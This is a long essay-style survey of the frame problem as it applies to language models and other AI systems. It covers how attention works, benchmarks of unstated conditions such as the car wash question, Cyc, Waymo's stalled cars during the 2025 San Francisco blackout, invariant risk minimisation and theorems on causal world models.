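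Shanahan and Baars test their proposal against existing programs for reasoning by analogy, which search a memory of stored situations for one that resembles a new one. In the worst case, the work done by a program called ARCS grows with the square of the number of stored situations. They admit that this gives them only modest support, because the frame problem concerns very large memories. A second program, MAC/FAC, picks a few candidates with a crude filter that takes little computation, and compares only those in detail. A third, LISA, fits their architecture best, because it retrieves candidates in parallel and then compares them step by step. The designers of these programs did some of the selection themselves. The first stage of ARCS, for example, relies on similarities of meaning that somebody coded in advance.

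In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that something like a workspace had formed in a language model without anybody designing it. They looked for patterns of internal activity that make a model more likely to use a particular word later, averaging across a thousand texts. They found that the model also uses these patterns for reasoning it doesn't write down. When they suppressed the patterns, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

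In one of the experiments, described by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, researchers replaced the model's internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while it was reading a Spanish passage. When asked, the model said the passage was in French and gave the country's old currency as the franc, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. The workspace is also selective. Language models track the number of characters in a line, which helps them predict where it will end, but this count stays out of the workspace unless the task calls for it.

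These findings show that the model treats information differently depending on the task, but not how it determines what the task calls for or how often it leaves out something that matters. When the task is to report the length of a line, the length is obviously relevant. Isotropy concerns cases like the cocoa price, where the question doesn't indicate which facts are relevant. In a closer example, the model read fabricated search results, and words such as "fake" and "fraud" appeared in the workspace even though its answer did not necessarily mention them. This shows that the model can pick up a relevant fact unprompted, but not how reliably it does so.

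The report also gives limited support to the mechanism that Shanahan and Baars proposed. Gurnee and colleagues observed some competition, but they write that specialised processors competing for entry have no clear counterpart in this kind of network. Dehaene and Naccache note that later analyses found fairly abrupt, all-or-nothing changes in the workspace when the evidence was ambiguous, but they think the kind of competitive entry seen in brains has yet to be fully demonstrated.

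### Whether neural networks escape

Fodor's argument concerns computations over sentence-like representations, but W. F. G. Haselager and J. F. H. van Rappard argued in 1998 that neural networks, which compute with numbers, also have a frame problem. As Shanahan and Baars report it, the argument is that the problem arises for neural networks if we accept that a theory of mind must explain the systematicity of thought.

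Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, illustrate systematicity with the fact that anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". A mind that can recombine what it knows in this way, and can represent 1,000 things and 100 relations between them, can form about 100 million such thoughts. It needs some way to find the useful ones, whether it stores thoughts as sentences or as patterns of numbers. The philosopher Richard Samuels also argued in 2010 that the frame problem can arise for neural networks.

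Networks have an advantage with the computational problem because training does much of the selecting before the system has to act. They also avoid the regress of contexts, because they respond to input without consulting a rule about which features to use.

This advantage depends on training having found the right features. Santiago and Lendaris (2005), in *Reinforcement Learning and the Frame Problem*, also hold that neural networks have their own frame problem, and they claim to solve it with a form of reinforcement learning that takes context into account. In any such solution, the system learns what is relevant, as language models now do on a very large scale.

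### Attention as learned relevance

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network that represents each word or piece of a word, called a *token*, as a list of numbers. The lists pass through a series of layers that revise them. Much of the revision is the work of a mechanism called *attention*, which determines how much each token affects each other token. Suppose a model has to continue this text:

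- The bomb is on the wagon with the battery. The walls are blue. Pulling the wagon out will save the battery but also move the

To predict the next word well, the model should draw on "bomb" and not on "blue". At each layer, attention revises the list for the final "the" in four steps:

1. The network multiplies the list for each token by three tables of learned weights. This produces three new lists, called a query, a key and a value.
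2. It compares the query of the final "the" with the key of each token in the text so far. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results and divides by a constant, which gives that token a score.
3. It turns the scores into shares that add up to one. A token with score s gets e^s divided by the total of e^s over all the tokens.
4. It adds up the values of the tokens, each multiplied by its share, and uses the result to revise the list for the final "the".

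If we consider only "bomb", "wagon" and "blue", with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their shares are 67, 24 and 9 per cent, so the value of "bomb" has the largest effect. The tables of weights stay fixed after training, but the network calculates new shares for every text. If the text had continued with a question about the colour of the walls, "blue" could have received the largest share. A layer usually runs this calculation several times in parallel, with different tables, so it can track different relationships.

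Attention casts doubt on part of Fodor's argument, though it doesn't fully answer it. Millière and Buckner write that the shares "reflect contextual relevance". Every step is local arithmetic on lists of numbers, yet after a few layers the list for one token can depend on all the text before it. So a computation made of local steps can respond to a fact in a way that depends on many others. Fodor could answer that a text is much smaller than a person's stock of beliefs. But a language model also draws on a great deal of knowledge stored in its weights, and it doesn't search that knowledge fact by fact.

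Within the text, attention solves the computational problem in a rather brute-force way. In its standard form it compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Like R2D1, it checks the irrelevant items too. This is practical because each check is a short piece of arithmetic and the hardware can do many at once.

The epistemological problem remains, because the tables of weights come from training on a finite sample. A token gets a large share if tokens like it helped with predictions on that sample. BERT is also a transformer, and its 100 copies still differed in whether they treated word order as relevant to what a sentence implies.

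In other cases, learned relevance carries over well. Millière and Buckner describe models trained only on sentences in which the verb comes right next to its subject. Such sentences fit two rules equally well, one that matches the verb to its subject and one that matches it to the nearest noun. The rules give different verbs in a sentence like "The keys to the cabinet are here". The models generalised correctly to sentences in which many words separated the subject from the verb. Since the training sentences fit both rules, the models' inductive bias must have favoured the right one.

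Attention lets a network learn what is relevant, but whether it learns correctly depends on the sample and the bias. Millière and Buckner report that language models which solve advanced mathematical problems can still fail on variants of trick questions, such as whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. Critics attribute this to oversensitivity to irrelevant features of a task. Much of the work Millière and Buckner cite dates from 2023 and 2024, so newer models may well do better. People have a similar weakness, since they more readily accept an invalid argument when its conclusion is believable.

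Attention is also limited to the tokens in the model's context. If the text about the wagon never mentions the bomb, no token for the bomb can receive attention. The possibility of a bomb can then affect the model's answer only through the weights it learned in training.

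## Language models and conditions nobody states

A language model could connect the wagon and the bomb because the text mentioned both. People who ask for advice rarely mention everything their plan depends on, so a model that advises them has to fill in the rest. Since 2025, researchers have tested this, first with a puzzle that lists the facts and then with questions that leave out the one that matters.

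### Ten facts about a city

*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) presents a version of the frame problem in plain English. The model plays a guide in a city where ten things are going on, including an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, trains running late, children playing in the square, and mimosa blooming in a park. A visitor wants to go to the library, and the model has to decide which facts affect the route and which it can ignore. The prompt then adds that the path near a café has closed and that the visitor wants to take a train to a museum afterwards, so the late trains now matter, though they probably made no difference to the first trip.

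Oka gave this prompt to 13 models, five times each. Four were commercial models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nine were small open models. Oka gave each answer up to 10 points on each of six criteria, including the selection of relevant information and the ability to adapt to the new facts. Several of the commercial models scored consistently high, while the open ones varied. Oka concludes that some models may be acquiring the capacities needed to respond sensibly to the frame problem.

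One prompt is weak evidence for that conclusion. The models had to pick the relevant facts from a list of ten, whereas Dennett's robots had to find the fact about the bomb among thousands. The frame problem is also famous, so the models' training text very likely included discussions of it. A model could have learned from these that a good answer separates relevant facts from irrelevant ones. If Oka made up the city, a model could not have memorised the answer for it, but five answers to the same prompt mostly measure how consistent a model's answers to that prompt are. Testing whether a model can recognise what matters requires many new situations, including some in which nobody mentions the decisive fact.

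### The car wash question

In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four AI assistants that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The question spread widely, and the company Opper AI tested it on 53 models. Only five answered correctly every time.

Walking is a good way to reach a car wash 50 metres away, but you can't wash a car there unless the car is there too. This unstated condition is like the need for oars in McCarthy's rowboat example of the qualification problem.

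Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly a model leans towards each answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Li and colleagues put the question to a model, added a cue for its final answer, and compared the probabilities of the two words:

score = ln(probability of "walk" / probability of "drive")

This score is called the log-odds. It is zero when the model is equally likely to give either answer, positive when "walk" is more likely, and negative when "drive" is more likely. A score of 2.3 means "walk" is about ten times as likely as "drive".

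Researchers tested seven open models on three errands, each worded six ways: washing a car at a car wash 100 metres away, filling the tank at a gas station 50 metres away, and replacing a flat tyre at a shop 80 metres away. Six of the models favoured walking in every wording of the car wash question, with average scores from 2.2 to 13.8. Across all three errands, these six got only 9 of 108 prompts right. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, got 16 of 18 right, including every wording of the car wash question.

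Li and colleagues then changed the distance in steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. If a model treated the car's presence as a requirement, the distance to the car wash should make no difference, and its score should stay below zero throughout. But in all seven models, the score for the car wash fell with distance in much the same way as the score for coffee. The correlation between the two curves was between 0.80 and 0.97, and the car wash curve was simply lower. These are the figures for four of the models:

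| Model | Coffee, 10 m away | Car wash, 10 m away | Average difference over all distances | Shortest distance at which it favoured driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.7 | 12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.4 | 4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.6 | 2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

The goal of washing the car shifted every model towards driving. The shift was largest in Qwen3-4B, but that model had such a strong bias towards walking short distances that it still gave the wrong answer. GPT-OSS-120B shifted only a quarter as far, and it answered correctly because it had little bias towards walking, even for a coffee 10 metres away. Someone who saw only its answer at 100 metres would have concluded that it understood the car has to be at the car wash, but it had combined the goal and the distance in much the same way as the other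 models.

A model's score can change with distance while its advice stays right. For example, it could favour driving slightly at 10 metres and overwhelmingly at 100 kilometres. This is roughly what happened when Li and colleagues varied how far someone would have to carry a large purchase. The curves again had similar shapes, but the goal shifted the scores enough that four of the six models tested were right at every distance. In the car wash case, models went wrong because the shift was too small. The method requires an immediate answer, so it measures which option a model initially favours, not what it would recommend after reasoning in writing.

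### Taking the condition away

Now that the car wash question is famous, a model could get it right by learning that "drive" is the answer to such questions. We could detect this by asking whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. The car doesn't need to be there for that, so a model that had only learned to answer "drive" would be wrong.

Li and colleagues built a test called CORE-100 from 100 pairs of scenarios. In each pair, one version has an unstated condition that rules out the tempting choice, and a small edit removes that condition in the other. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch with a lamp, so the object is no longer too heavy to carry. Five people rated each version, and Li and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four agreed on the right action for each version. The pairs were new, and each batch was finalized before any model was tested on it.

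Ten models judged the pairs in July 2026, choosing between two options each time. All ten wrongly applied an absent condition more often than they missed one that was present. They made the first mistake in 12 to 39 per cent of trials where the condition was absent, compared with 10 per cent for the human raters. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time the condition applied, but wrong in 18 per cent of trials when it did not. DeepSeek V4 Pro did best overall, slightly better than the raters. The human figures are probably too favourable, though, because the same ratings were used to choose which scenarios to keep.

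The opposite mistake was mostly confined to cases like the car wash, where something has to be at the destination. The models got 73 per cent of these cases right on average, compared with at least 92 per cent for every other kind of condition. When someone wanted new tyres put on their car at a shop across the street, the models recommended driving only 46 per cent of the time on average.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 16 of these new variants right, and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 96 per cent, so they can't have succeeded by memorising the car wash question. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got only 47 per cent. Choosing between two options may be easier than giving open-ended advice. In an earlier set of prompts by Li and colleagues, where models answered in their own words, Claude Opus 4.6 got 81 per cent of such cases right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91 per cent. The two sets contain different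 scenarios, so the format may not be the only reason for the lower scores.

### Plans that cannot work

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, attribute failures like these to *salience bias*, in which prominent details, especially numbers, draw a model into a calculation while it overlooks something that makes the task impossible. To test this, they built SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 requests that no plan can satisfy. In one, someone has to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, up to 8 kilograms at a time, and asks how many trips this will take and what they will cost. In another, a shopper plans to pay a supermarket with amusement park tokens and asks how much change to expect.

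An answer counts as correct only if it points out the problem and declines to do the calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of 12 models, with 54.8 per cent, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5 per cent. Eight scored below 30 per cent. On average, the models did worse on requests that contained more numbers.

These figures don't measure how often models make such mistakes in everyday use. Wu and colleagues repeatedly rewrote the requests and kept versions that made a strong model fail. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were among the models they used for this, so some of the requests were chosen because one of these two had failed on them.

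The scoring is also strict. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, pointed out the problem early in about 71 per cent of its answers, but in 44 per cent it went on to produce the plan anyway, and Wu and colleagues counted those as failures. Some surely were, but a user who is told that sand will run out of an open funnel, and that a closed container of the same size would need 38 trips, has learned what they needed to know.

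Four models took both SaliTrap and the test with paired scenarios:

| Model | Right when the condition applies (%) | Right when the condition is absent (%) | SaliTrap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3 | 88.3 | 14.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4 | 87.9 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 81.6 | 44.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6 | 69.4 | 41.2 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro almost always noticed the unstated condition in the paired scenarios, but avoided only one in seven of the traps in SaliTrap. One reason may be that the paired scenarios offer the right action as an option, whereas a SaliTrap request asks for a calculation and the model has to object unprompted. The two Western models did better on SaliTrap but worse on the paired scenarios where the condition was absent. They may be readier to see obstacles everywhere, which would help on SaliTrap because every request contains one. Four models are too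 few to establish this, but the comparison shows that neither test alone measures a general ability to recognise what matters.

All these models were available by July 2026, and their scores are not a measure of the stronger models that have come out since.

### Why models miss the condition

Models that fail the car wash question still know that a car has to be at a car wash to be washed. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question twenty times, with a distance of 100 metres, and it recommended walking every time. When Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner was walking, the model corrected itself in 95 per cent of cases. That follow-up nearly gives away the answer, but a model that lacked the knowledge could not have used it. When Li and colleagues stated the condition in their new scenarios, for instance by adding that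 the couch was far too heavy to carry, every model chose the right action at least 95 per cent of the time.

Alternatively, the question may be ambiguous. It doesn't specify where the car is, and someone might want to walk over first to check the queue. Asking "walk or drive?" also suggests that both are real options. Like McCarthy's traveller who asks about a bridge, a model that recommends walking hasn't contradicted anything in the question. People may also find the scenario awkward. One scenario that failed Li and colleagues' screening appears, from its label, to be the car wash, although it may have failed only because raters found the wording unnatural.

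But ambiguity doesn't explain the answers that models give. A model can respond to uncertainty about where the car is with a clarifying question or a stated assumption. In about 70 per cent of the failures that Jo classified, the model instead treated the question as one about distance. When Jo told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user's car was parked in the driveway at home, which removes most of the ambiguity, the model still recommended driving only 6 times out of 20.

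The remaining explanation is that models have the knowledge but don't use it properly. Wu and colleagues support this with a follow-up to SaliTrap. They took only failed answers in which four models had pointed out the problem but then gone along with the request, and asked the same models about the impossible step alone, without the numbers or the task. The models recognised the problem in 90 to 97 per cent of these cases. This result can't show that models had the knowledge in the other failures, where they never mentioned any problem. Those failures made up 31 per cent of all answers for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 60 per cent for some weaker models.

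In the car wash distance experiment, the goal did affect the answer, but not by enough, so "knowledge that models don't use" isn't quite the right description either. This looks like a form of shortcut learning, since "walk if it's near" is good advice for most errands and a model that relied on it would rarely be wrong.

### Asking models to reason first

A better prompt might get a model to use relevant knowledge it already has. Jo's most successful single change was to have Claude Sonnet 4.5 describe the situation, the task, the action and the result before making a recommendation, which raised its score from 0 to 17 out of 20. Adding facts about the user's car gave a score of 6, and combining the two changes gave 19.

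Jo's explanation is that a language model writes one word at a time, and each word becomes part of the text it continues from. Once the model has written that the task is to get the car to the car wash, the missing condition is part of that text. The model had described the task in terms of the car in all 17 correct answers and in terms of the person in the three wrong ones.

The improvement did not carry over to a longer prompt. A follow-up paper, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the original ten-line prompt, the model recommended driving in all 100 answers in a repeat test. Jo then added the same four steps to the prompt of a job-interview coaching product, which is more than 60 lines long. With that prompt, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

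Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In one separate trial, the model's response opened with "Walk", went through the four steps, identified that the car had to be there, and ended by advising the user to drive. This fits the explanation, but the long prompt also told the model to act as a candidate in a job interview, and Jo did not test the instructions one at a time. Jo also did not try Claude Sonnet 4.6 without the four steps, so we can't tell how much of its perfect score was due to the steps rather than the newer model. Both studies are small and use a single question and a single family of models.

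A prompt can also raise a model's score just by making it more likely to object. Wu and colleagues told two models to check, before answering, whether the tools and conditions in a request could do the job. This raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's SaliTrap score from 13.4 to 42.5 per cent and GLM-5.1's from 25.9 to 57.4 per cent. But every request in SaliTrap is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would score well even if it reasoned poorly.

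Li and colleagues' paired scenarios can detect when a model respects a condition that doesn't apply. The researchers tried three instructions on four models: to think step by step, to list the necessary conditions, and to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations reliably improved a model's ability to tell the two versions of a scenario apart, by about 4 percentage points. Listing conditions made GPT-5.4 slightly worse, because it then respected more conditions that didn't apply. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most prominent thing in the question was unavailable, made DeepSeek R1 commit this error in an additional 31 per cent of trials. Most of the models already did well when the condition applied, which left little room for improvement there. Still, the results suggest that reminding a model to look for hidden conditions doesn't help it much in judging which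 ones are real.

### When the conditions are in the prompt

Models can also make mistakes when every condition and effect is written down. *ProRAC* (Wu and Liu, 2025) tested three models on puzzles about stacking blocks, moving crates and driving trucks. The models had to work out what was true after up to 19 actions, or whether an action was possible.

Wu and Liu sorted the typical mistakes by the classical problem that each resembles:

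- After an action, a model sometimes changed the recorded state of an unrelated object, or failed to update a related one, as in the frame problem.
- A model sometimes missed an indirect effect, as in the ramification problem. When it moved a block from the top of another block to the table, it didn't record that the lower block now had nothing on it.
- A model sometimes invented extra conditions for an action, or failed to notice that the stated ones were met. Wu and Liu connect this with the qualification problem.

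The last comparison is loose, because here the prompt listed all the conditions. Wu and Liu describe these mistakes without counting them, so we can't tell which was most common. They found wrong answers in one of the standard sets of puzzles and corrected the ones they noticed. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, which are old by 2026 standards, and newer models may do better.

Their method, ProRAC, was meant to reduce such mistakes. It has the model list the state of every object, then calls the model again after each action to update the list. In one set of puzzles about the effects of actions, this raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 52 to 100 per cent and GPT-4o's from 46 to 91 per cent, but it often made GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the three, less accurate. The method also has to start with a complete list of objects and rules. A puzzle about blocks can supply one, but someone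 asking about a car wash has left out the fact that the list would need.

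## Wider data and causal assumptions

When people leave out facts that a system needs, its designers can try to supply those facts in advance. The best-known attempt to do this by hand is Cyc, a project the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984. People wrote down common sense as sentences of logic, and a program deduced further facts from them. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) named two major limitations in building large software: the amount of labour and a program's brittleness on problems "not foreseen by its builders".

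Cyc was meant to contain general statements rather than a list of situations. A statement such as "whatever is on a wagon moves with the wagon" applies to a bomb, a cake or anything else, so its author doesn't have to foresee each case. But someone still has to think of each statement, and Cyc needed a great many. In 1986 Lenat estimated that it would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work. By 2017 his team had spent about 2,000 person-years and written roughly 24 million rules and assertions.

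In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Lenat still argued that machine learning would be flawed without some hand-coded knowledge. Programs could excel at Go, he said, but that was very different from holding long conversations that lead people to decisions involving human life. Language models now hold long conversations and get most of their common sense from text instead of hand-written rules. So hand-coding no longer looks necessary for acquiring such knowledge, although the car wash question showed that models don't always use it properly.

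### The cost of covering rare cases

Designers who train a system on very large amounts of data do not have to think of each fact themselves, because they can collect whatever people have written or recorded. But rare situations are also rare in the data. We can work out how much data it takes to cover them if we assume something about how quickly situations get rarer.

Suppose the k-th commonest kind of errand has a probability proportional to k^(−a), where a is greater than 1. If a is 2, the second commonest kind turns up a quarter as often as the commonest, and the tenth commonest a hundredth as often. Leaving out constants, the calculation goes like this:

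1. In n errands, the expected number of errands of kind k is n × k^(−a).
2. This is above one as long as k is less than n^(1/a). The robot has therefore probably met the commonest n^(1/a) kinds and missed most of the rest.
3. All the kinds beyond the K-th have a combined probability of about K^(−(a−1)).
4. Putting n^(1/a) in place of K gives an unseen probability of about n^(−(a−1)/a).

If a is 2, the unseen probability falls with the square root of n, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as much data. If a is 1.5, it takes 1,000 times as much, and if a is 1.1, it takes 100 billion times as much. Including the constants gives these figures:

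| Errands recorded | Chance that the next errand is of an unseen kind, a = 2 (%) | The same, a = 1.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 4.4 |
| 1 million | 0.069 | 0.94 |
| 100 million | 0.0069 | 0.20 |

The first figure is close to the Good–Turing estimate of 0.6 per cent for the robot's 10,000 errands. At 100 errands a day, the designers would need 27 years to collect the million errands in the second row.

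This calculation measures how often the robot meets something new, not how often it makes a mistake, and a learner can handle a case it has never seen. A robot that goes by weight will pull out its first wedding cake correctly. More data of the right sort can also help with cases it doesn't contain. CoinRun agents trained with coins in the last fifth of a level, for example, could find them anywhere. The calculation is therefore too pessimistic about a learner that generalises well, but it may be too optimistic about one that relies on a shortcut, which can also fail in situations it has met only a few times.

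### Self-driving cars

Developers of self-driving cars can simulate rare events instead of waiting for them. If a child runs out from behind a bus once in a million miles, a simulator can produce the scene 10,000 times in an afternoon, with different speeds, weather and light. The developers still have to decide which scenes to simulate and what to vary in them. The simulator also has to get the consequences right, which is harder for events that nobody has recorded.

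Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in San Francisco and other American cities, can point to a record of 100 million miles in response to such worries. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports the company's claim that its cars have 88 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse in San Francisco than human drivers do. A reduction of that size would matter a great deal, but the figure is an average over ordinary driving and counts only crashes.

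On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes videos of Waymo cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. The county transportation authority's summary of a March 2026 hearing, *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* (SFCTA), reports that more than 1,500 of the cars stalled and that people had to retrieve at least 63 by hand. At least three hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Waymo's representative had earlier told a state commission that its cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", as Axios reported in *Waymo stays mum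 on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), confirms the cause but doesn't give the number of stalled cars. Waymo had designed the cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But a car would occasionally send a request for a person to confirm that its choice was safe. During the outage, the cars sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for a response.

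According to KQED, Waymo said in March 2026 that it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. If 1,500 cars had requested a check at the same moment and each check took a minute, the 70 operators would have needed more than 20 minutes to answer them all. The company's emergency phone line also failed to keep up with calls, and one city emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

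People had foreseen much of this event. Waymo's engineers had a rule for dark traffic lights and a procedure for checking uncertain cases, which the company says had worked in smaller outages. Before the state approved the service, city transport and fire officials had flagged dozens of reports of robotaxis standing still and blocking traffic, according to Fortune (2025). Waymo had not prepared well enough for so many cars needing help at once. It had set up the checks in its early days "out of an abundance of caution", and was still adapting them to the size of its fleet.

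A simulator that sent one car at a time through a dark junction could have run for years without revealing this. Counting miles can miss it too. By the rule of three, an event that never happened in 100 million independent miles probably happens fewer than three times per 100 million miles. But a power cut puts hundreds of cars in the same situation on the same evening, so their miles are not independent.

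The event is only indirect evidence about learning systems, because the failure was mainly in a procedure that people had designed and staffed. But it shows that a company with a very large record can list every factor in a failure and still miss the combination. Waymo has since updated its cars with information about regional outages, which should help in the next outage. The Star's *After power outage, San Francisco wonders* (2025) reports that the event raised alarms about a bigger disaster, such as a major earthquake. An earthquake could combine dark traffic lights with blocked roads and failing phone networks.

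### Relations that survive a change of building

Designers could try to make the system learn relations that stay the same when the situation changes, instead of covering more situations. Causal relations are good candidates. Suppose that in the robot's office building, 20 per cent of the floors it has to cross are wet, and the wagon's wheels slip on 80 per cent of wet floors but never on dry ones. The cleaner puts a yellow sign on 90 per cent of wet floors and never on a dry one. The wheels therefore slip on 80 per cent of floors with a sign and 2 per cent of floors without one. A robot that stops for signs does almost as well as one that checks whether the floor is wet.

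In the next building, the cleaner leaves the signs out all the time, so a robot that stops for signs cannot make its deliveries. Floors are wet as often as before, and the wheels now slip in only 16 per cent of cases with a sign. But they still slip on 80 per cent of wet floors. Water makes wheels slip in any building, while how well a sign indicates water depends on the cleaner's habits.

A causal relation holds through changes that don't affect its mechanism, but not through every change. If the next building's wagons had better tyres, the figure of 80 per cent would change. The designers therefore need some reason to think that moving to a new building doesn't affect the mechanism.

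### Learning from several environments

Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a way to find such stable relations in 2019, called *invariant risk minimisation*. The designers collect data from several environments, such as different buildings, and label each example with the one it came from. They divide the system into two parts. The first part, Φ, extracts features from the input, and the second, w, turns those features into a prediction. If R_e is the average error in environment e, training looks for the Φ and w that

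- make the sum of R_e over all the training environments as small as possible,
- on condition that, given Φ, no other choice of w would do better in any one of those environments.

Suppose the designers add data from a second building, where the cleaner often forgets to remove the signs, so only half of them stand on wet floors. The best forecast from a sign is an 80 per cent chance of losing grip in the first building and 40 per cent in the second. No single w can be the best in both, so the condition excludes a Φ that extracts only the sign. The best forecast from a wet floor is 80 per cent in both buildings, so the condition allows a Φ that extracts the state of the floor. With data from the first building alone, the condition would exclude neither Φ.

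Two buildings are enough here because only one feature misleads. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments the method needs in general. In their model, some features have the same relation to the right answer in every environment, while the relation of others varies. They assumed unlimited data from each environment, so any failure would be due to the method.

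When the input is a linear function of the features, the method finds the right predictor if there are more environments than dimensions of the varying features. Otherwise, it relies on some of the varying features. With 1,000 varying dimensions, the designers would need data from 1,001 buildings. With too few buildings, there is even a predictor that uses only the varying features and has a lower training error than the right one. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have far more varying dimensions than there are environments available.

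Their result for the non-linear case is worse. A predictor can satisfy the method's usual training objective almost perfectly and match the right predictor on nearly all the training data, yet behave like an ordinarily trained system in any environment that is different enough. If the misleading relations are reversed there, its accuracy is close to zero. Such a predictor exists unless the training environments roughly cover the possible ones. The proof doesn't show that training would find this predictor, only that the objective doesn't rule it out. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that the method can often be expected to do no better than ordinary training. Designers then still face the problem of coverage, but they have to cover whole environments instead of single cases.

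Ordinary training does worse than some other methods on some tests that researchers built to mislead it. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) compares methods on pictures of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the right answer in training but misleads in the test. In one version, ordinary training had an average loss, a measure of error, of 0.13 on the training data and 0.73 on the test. Invariant risk minimisation, with one way of solving the optimisation problem, had losses of 0.17 and 0.47. This was a clear improvement on the test, though an ideal predictor had a test loss of 0.24.

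Its loss was 0.69 on both when the same problem was solved another way. A predictor that always gives two possible answers even odds has this same loss. Such a predictor is perfectly invariant because it ignores its input in every environment. Requiring w to be the best choice in every environment therefore doesn't guarantee that the system has learned anything useful.

The method also needs someone to divide the data into environments. If the designers mixed the two buildings' records, averaging would hide the difference between the cleaners. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes a later method, ZIN, that infers the division from additional information about each example. The designers no longer have to label the buildings, but they must record something that differs between them in the right way, such as who was cleaning.

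### What a robust agent must have learned

These difficulties might suggest that designers should do without causal knowledge and look for another route to robustness. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, there is no other route:

- A fixed set of variables, each with finitely many values, describes the world, and causal relations link them.
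- The agent observes some of the variables and makes one decision. Its score depends on the decision and on the variables, but the decision doesn't affect the variables.
- A shift is an outside change to the variables, such as fixing one of them at a certain value, or a random choice among such changes. The agent knows which shift has happened.

If the agent makes the best possible decision under every such shift, then for almost all tasks of this kind its decisions determine the entire causal network behind its score, including the probabilities. If its decisions are only nearly the best, they determine the network approximately, and when the shortfall is small, the possible error grows in proportion to it. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make nearly the best decisions under these shifts.

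The proof shows how to infer the network from the agent's decisions. Suppose the robot scores 1 for pulling the wagon when the wheels grip, −1 for pulling when they don't, and 0 for waiting. We tell it that somebody has soaked the floor with probability q, and has otherwise spread sand, which guarantees a good grip. If the wheels lose their grip on a fraction p of soaked floors, the average score for pulling is 1 − 2pq, so the robot should pull when q is below 1/(2p) and wait when it is above. We raise q gradually until the robot switches from pulling to waiting. If it switches at 62.5 per cent, p must be 80 per cent. We can recover this probability from the robot's decisions even if the robot contains no explicit statement of it.

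We can also tell the robot that somebody has put out signs at random. A robot that has learned only that signs and slipping go together will stop for no reason. To pass this test as well, it has to treat a sign as a result of the cleaner noticing water, not as something that affects the wheels.

The theorem doesn't show how a system could learn the network. The office records show that signs and slipping go together, but they would show the same thing if signs made floors slippery. Richens and Everitt point out that observations of two variables generally don't reveal which one affects the other. To find out, a learner needs either data from deliberate changes, such as putting out signs on dry floors, or an assumption about what causes what. Richens and Everitt add that even a system with an incentive to learn a causal model can't do so if the training data cannot identify it.

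Their sequel concerns an agent that faces new goals instead of a changed world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and reach. The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent has to achieve goals made up of as many as n steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. By offering it choices between pairs of incompatible goals and observing which it pursues, we can estimate the probability P of any transition. The error of this estimate is at most

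√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

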